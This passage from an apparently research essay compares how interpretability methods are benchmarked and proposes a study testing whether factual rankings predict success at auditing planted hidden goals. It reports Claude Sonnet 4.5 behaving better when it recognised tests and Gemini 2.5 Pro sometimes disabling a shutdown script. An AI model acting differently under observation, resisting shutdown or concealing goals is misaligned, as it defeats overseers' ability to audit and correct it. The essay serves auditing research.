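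MIB's circuit track also shows that the best method can depend on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues give each method two scores because they think researchers have two legitimate aims. One score measures how well a method finds the components that help the model do a task, and the other measures how well it reproduces everything the model does, including its mistakes. A method that learns which connections to keep is competitive on the second score but less so on the first. So the best method for finding a model's goals could easily differ from the best one for finding facts about continents.

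Mueller and colleagues could reply that they rank localization methods, not auditing tools, and that they intend MIB to grow. A task based on a planted goal would be a natural addition. Until someone adds one, only tasks with known answers support the claim to generality.

### Judging methods by their use

Nanda and colleagues would judge methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen because success should mean progress towards a real goal, such as catching a model that schemes against its developers. Their reasons come partly from spending much of 2024 working on SAEs. They improved the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active units, but couldn't say what a lower reconstruction error meant for anyone using an SAE. They learned more from seeing SAE probes do poorly on unfamiliar data.

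When Chanin tracked SAEs through training, none of the benchmark metrics separated different SAEs as clearly and stably as the mean squared error of their reconstructions. The most reliable score was therefore the one that Nanda and colleagues found least informative, so there is little evidence that it is valid.

Their main example of success comes from an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than the steering vector. No factual benchmark would have predicted this use of steering, but it is only one case, and the researchers knew which concept they wanted to suppress.

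Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue more broadly for judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. A method for changing a model's refusals should have to beat a well-written prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. By this standard, MIB's concept track is incomplete because it compares DAS only with other ways of analysing activations.

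Judging interpretability methods by their usefulness replaces one general ranking with many specific ones, because people use the methods for different purposes. Orgad and colleagues want to count improvements in performance as well as safety, and they list audiences, from developers to policymakers, who need different kinds of output. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour and a regulator who wants evidence that it is absent could reasonably rank the same methods differently.

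Proxy tasks also have a validity problem. Nanda and colleagues warn that people who optimise for a proxy may fit its quirks. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every careful lie. Nanda and colleagues also hold studies of purpose-built model organisms to a higher standard, because such models may have quirks that won't generalise, yet they praise auditing games, which depend on these models. Testing on planted goals instead of continents therefore still requires an argument that the results extend to natural goals. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

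Another objection is that focusing on useful results drives out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, gives natural language autoencoders as an example. Users can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model that writes the descriptions may invent the reasoning that auditors want to monitor. This is a serious problem, but a good downstream test could detect it by counting false leads, which AuditBench's success rate doesn't measure.

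A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post raised a different worry, that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories in advance. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity. This dispute is mainly about which research to do, and less about how an auditor should choose among existing tools.

### Asking for stronger evidence

A method's success on a proxy doesn't show when the method will fail. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that proxy success supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that succeed on the proxy but fail on the real target. They want researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating and what their evidence leaves undecided.

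Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels, which a model's refusals can illustrate. If activations predict whether the model will refuse, they are associated with refusal. If changing the activations changes how often it refuses, they have a causal effect under the conditions tested. The third level requires showing that a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular request it had accepted. The researchers annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. Convention may explain some of this, since words such as "encodes" don't always imply a causal claim.

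Their account also gives a reason for rankings to change with the scoring procedure. To classify replies, a method needs only coordinates in which a flat boundary separates the two classes, even if those coordinates mix several concepts. Steering a model requires the group of directions that belongs to the concept, and editing one stored fact may require separating that fact from everything else. A probe can therefore classify well but steer badly. Finding a continent by swapping activations and noticing a goal by reading descriptions may also require different things of a method.

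Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In one of their examples, a translation model has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form for "doctor". If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron might represent being male or being a doctor, and only new cases can show which. Lie detectors have the same problem when every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, because they might be detecting the instruction.

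Lee and colleagues judge that none of four families of methods meets all three standards. They rate probing "yes" on reproducibility and "maybe" on the other two, and SAEs "no" on reproducibility and "maybe" on the other two. Attention, which explains outputs by the parts of the input a model weights most, fails all three. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the rating for a probe surely depends on what its user claims to have found.

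The main objection to stricter standards is that an auditor may not need them. When SAE output suggested asking about AI policy, the investigator could check the idea by talking to the model. The SAE unit only had to prompt a good question, not represent a unique causal variable. Nanda and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they clarified the prompt, it always complied, which gave them a causal test of their explanation without examining any activations.

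The objection is weaker when an audit finds nothing. An auditor can't confirm with a few questions that a model has no hidden goal, and needs to know when the method would have missed one. Joshi and colleagues concede that the strongest kind of evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, so a strict standard might leave the auditor with no acceptable tool. A reasonable compromise is to require much stronger evidence before relying on a method to rule out hidden goals than before using it to find leads to investigate.

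These positions are compatible enough that some researchers have argued for more than one of them. Four of MIB's authors also co-wrote the paper on actionable interpretability, and Mueller is an author of both MIB and the paper on causality. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) combines several of the demands in one checklist, which includes precise definitions, falsifiable claims, and tests in the setting where people will use the method. Researchers still dispute which evidence should decide between two methods when tests rank them differently.

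### A study that would test transfer

A direct test would use the same methods on the same language models, vary the concept, scoring procedure and information separately, and measure every possible combination. AuditBench is a convenient starting point because Sheshadri and colleagues planted its 14 behaviours in both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B. Researchers could run the RAVEL questions about cities on these models too, removing the difference in model size.

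They would also need planted facts. A model learns a city's continent during its original training, while AuditBench adds behaviours later by fine-tuning with a small set of extra weights. If methods ranked differently on the two, the cause might be the fine-tuning rather than the difference between facts and goals. Training some models on false facts about cities, with the same two techniques that AuditBench uses for behaviours, would separate these possibilities. The models' denials of their planted goals could serve as examples of lies, to be compared with their honest denials of other goals.

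If a goal appears only under some conditions, activations could be swapped between a conversation that triggers it and one that doesn't. For the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, one conversation can come from an Anthropic employee and an otherwise identical one from someone at another company. Asking for a one-word verdict on the user's work would make a successful swap as easy to score as a change from "Europe" to "Asia". For a goal that is always active, the swap would need activations from the model before fine-tuning, and these may not fit the fine-tuned model well.

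Within each condition, every method should get the same information. One condition could provide the concept's name and 3,000 labelled examples, another the name and 100 labelled examples, and a third neither the name nor any examples. In the third condition, DAS and probes could still be used if the investigator guessed at goals and wrote its own examples, but this should count towards its token budget. Every method should also get the same number of tuning attempts, on behaviours that the final test excludes.

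Some cells would remain empty. An activation oracle only describes activations, so it gives researchers nothing to swap. Prompting can't locate a concept either, but it could serve as a baseline. Researchers could tell the model to answer as though Paris were in Asia, then use RAVEL's formulas to check whether its answer about the continent changes while its answer about the language stays the same.

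The results would show which difference matters most. If DAS beats SAEs on both continents and goals when it has 3,000 labels, but loses on both when it has none, access to labels explains the reversal. If DAS loses on goals even with the same labels and the same kind of swap, the concept is a better explanation. If switching from swaps to classification changes the ranking for a single goal with the same labels, the scoring procedure is responsible. Repeating each test with new seeds would show how much reordering to expect from noise alone.

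The researchers should also add controls that a method could fail, such as a new role for the model or a copy of it with random weights. Different results could then support different positions.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Scores for facts under intervention predict scores for goals in blind audits | ranking methods by a general benchmark |
| Factual scores don't predict audits, but audits of some goals predict audits of others | judging methods by their use |
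| Methods with similar scores differ in audits, and the ones that passed the controls do better | stricter causal and scientific standards |
| Not even audits of similar goals agree | choosing tools separately for each audit |

The last result would be bad for everyone, since success on one planted goal would be weak evidence of success even on another planted goal. A mixed result is more likely. For example, factual scores might predict success when the auditor has labels but not when the goal is unknown.

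### How many methods would it need?

Suppose the true rank correlation between factual and audit scores is 0.5. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the approximate number of independent methods is

*n* = 3 + 1.06 × [(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(*r*)]²

Here *r* is the correlation, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The arctanh function adjusts for sampling error shrinking as correlations approach 1, and the factor of 1.06 allows for using ranks. For *r* = 0.5, arctanh(*r*) is 0.549 and *n* is about 31. With ten methods, the chance of detecting the correlation would be only about 30 per cent.

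Noise in the scores increases the number of methods needed to detect a correlation. If both scores had a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.5 between the abilities would appear as about 0.35 between the scores, and detecting it would take about 65 methods. Estimating a correlation precisely takes more methods than detecting it. With 31 methods and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.73, so the factual ranking might be nearly useless to an auditor or quite a good guide.

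Researchers could easily reach 31 by training many SAEs and several versions of DAS, but these wouldn't be 31 independent methods. Two SAEs that differ only in their number of active units have much the same strengths and weaknesses. If a scoring procedure happens to favour one, it will probably favour the other. A rough correction is

effective number = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *s*₁ × *s*₂]

where *N* is the number of variants, *m* is the number in each family, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the correlations between members of the same family on the two tests. For 30 variants in six families of five, with both correlations at 0.8, the effective number is 30 / 3.56, or about eight.

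Variants can also give the wrong answer. Here is an invented example with three SAEs and three versions of DAS.

| Variant | Factual score | Audit score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE 1 | 60 | 30 |
| SAE 2 | 62 | 28 |
| SAE 3 | 64 | 26 |
| DAS 1 | 74 | 50 |
| DAS 2 | 76 | 48 |
| DAS 3 | 78 | 46 |

Across all six methods, the rank correlation is positive (0.54) because DAS does better than SAEs on both tests. Within each family it is −1, so someone who used the factual benchmark to choose an SAE would pick the worst one for an audit. A study should therefore report the correlation between family averages separately from the correlations within families.

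The full study would be expensive. AuditBench runs 896 audits for each set of tools, so 31 methods would require nearly 28,000 audits. The investigator would write up to about 700 million tokens across them. Finding 31 distinct methods would also be hard. MIB's concept track started with five methods, and AxBench has nine with scores on both of its tasks. AuditBench has 13 configurations, but several are versions of the same tool.

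A smaller study could still test whether DAS beats SAEs at isolating goals when both have the same labels. It would need only two methods but many goals. If DAS did better on 12 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, and the results for different behaviours were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.3 per cent of the time. The study would show whether DAS's lead on continents extends to planted goals, but not whether factual rankings predict safety rankings in general.
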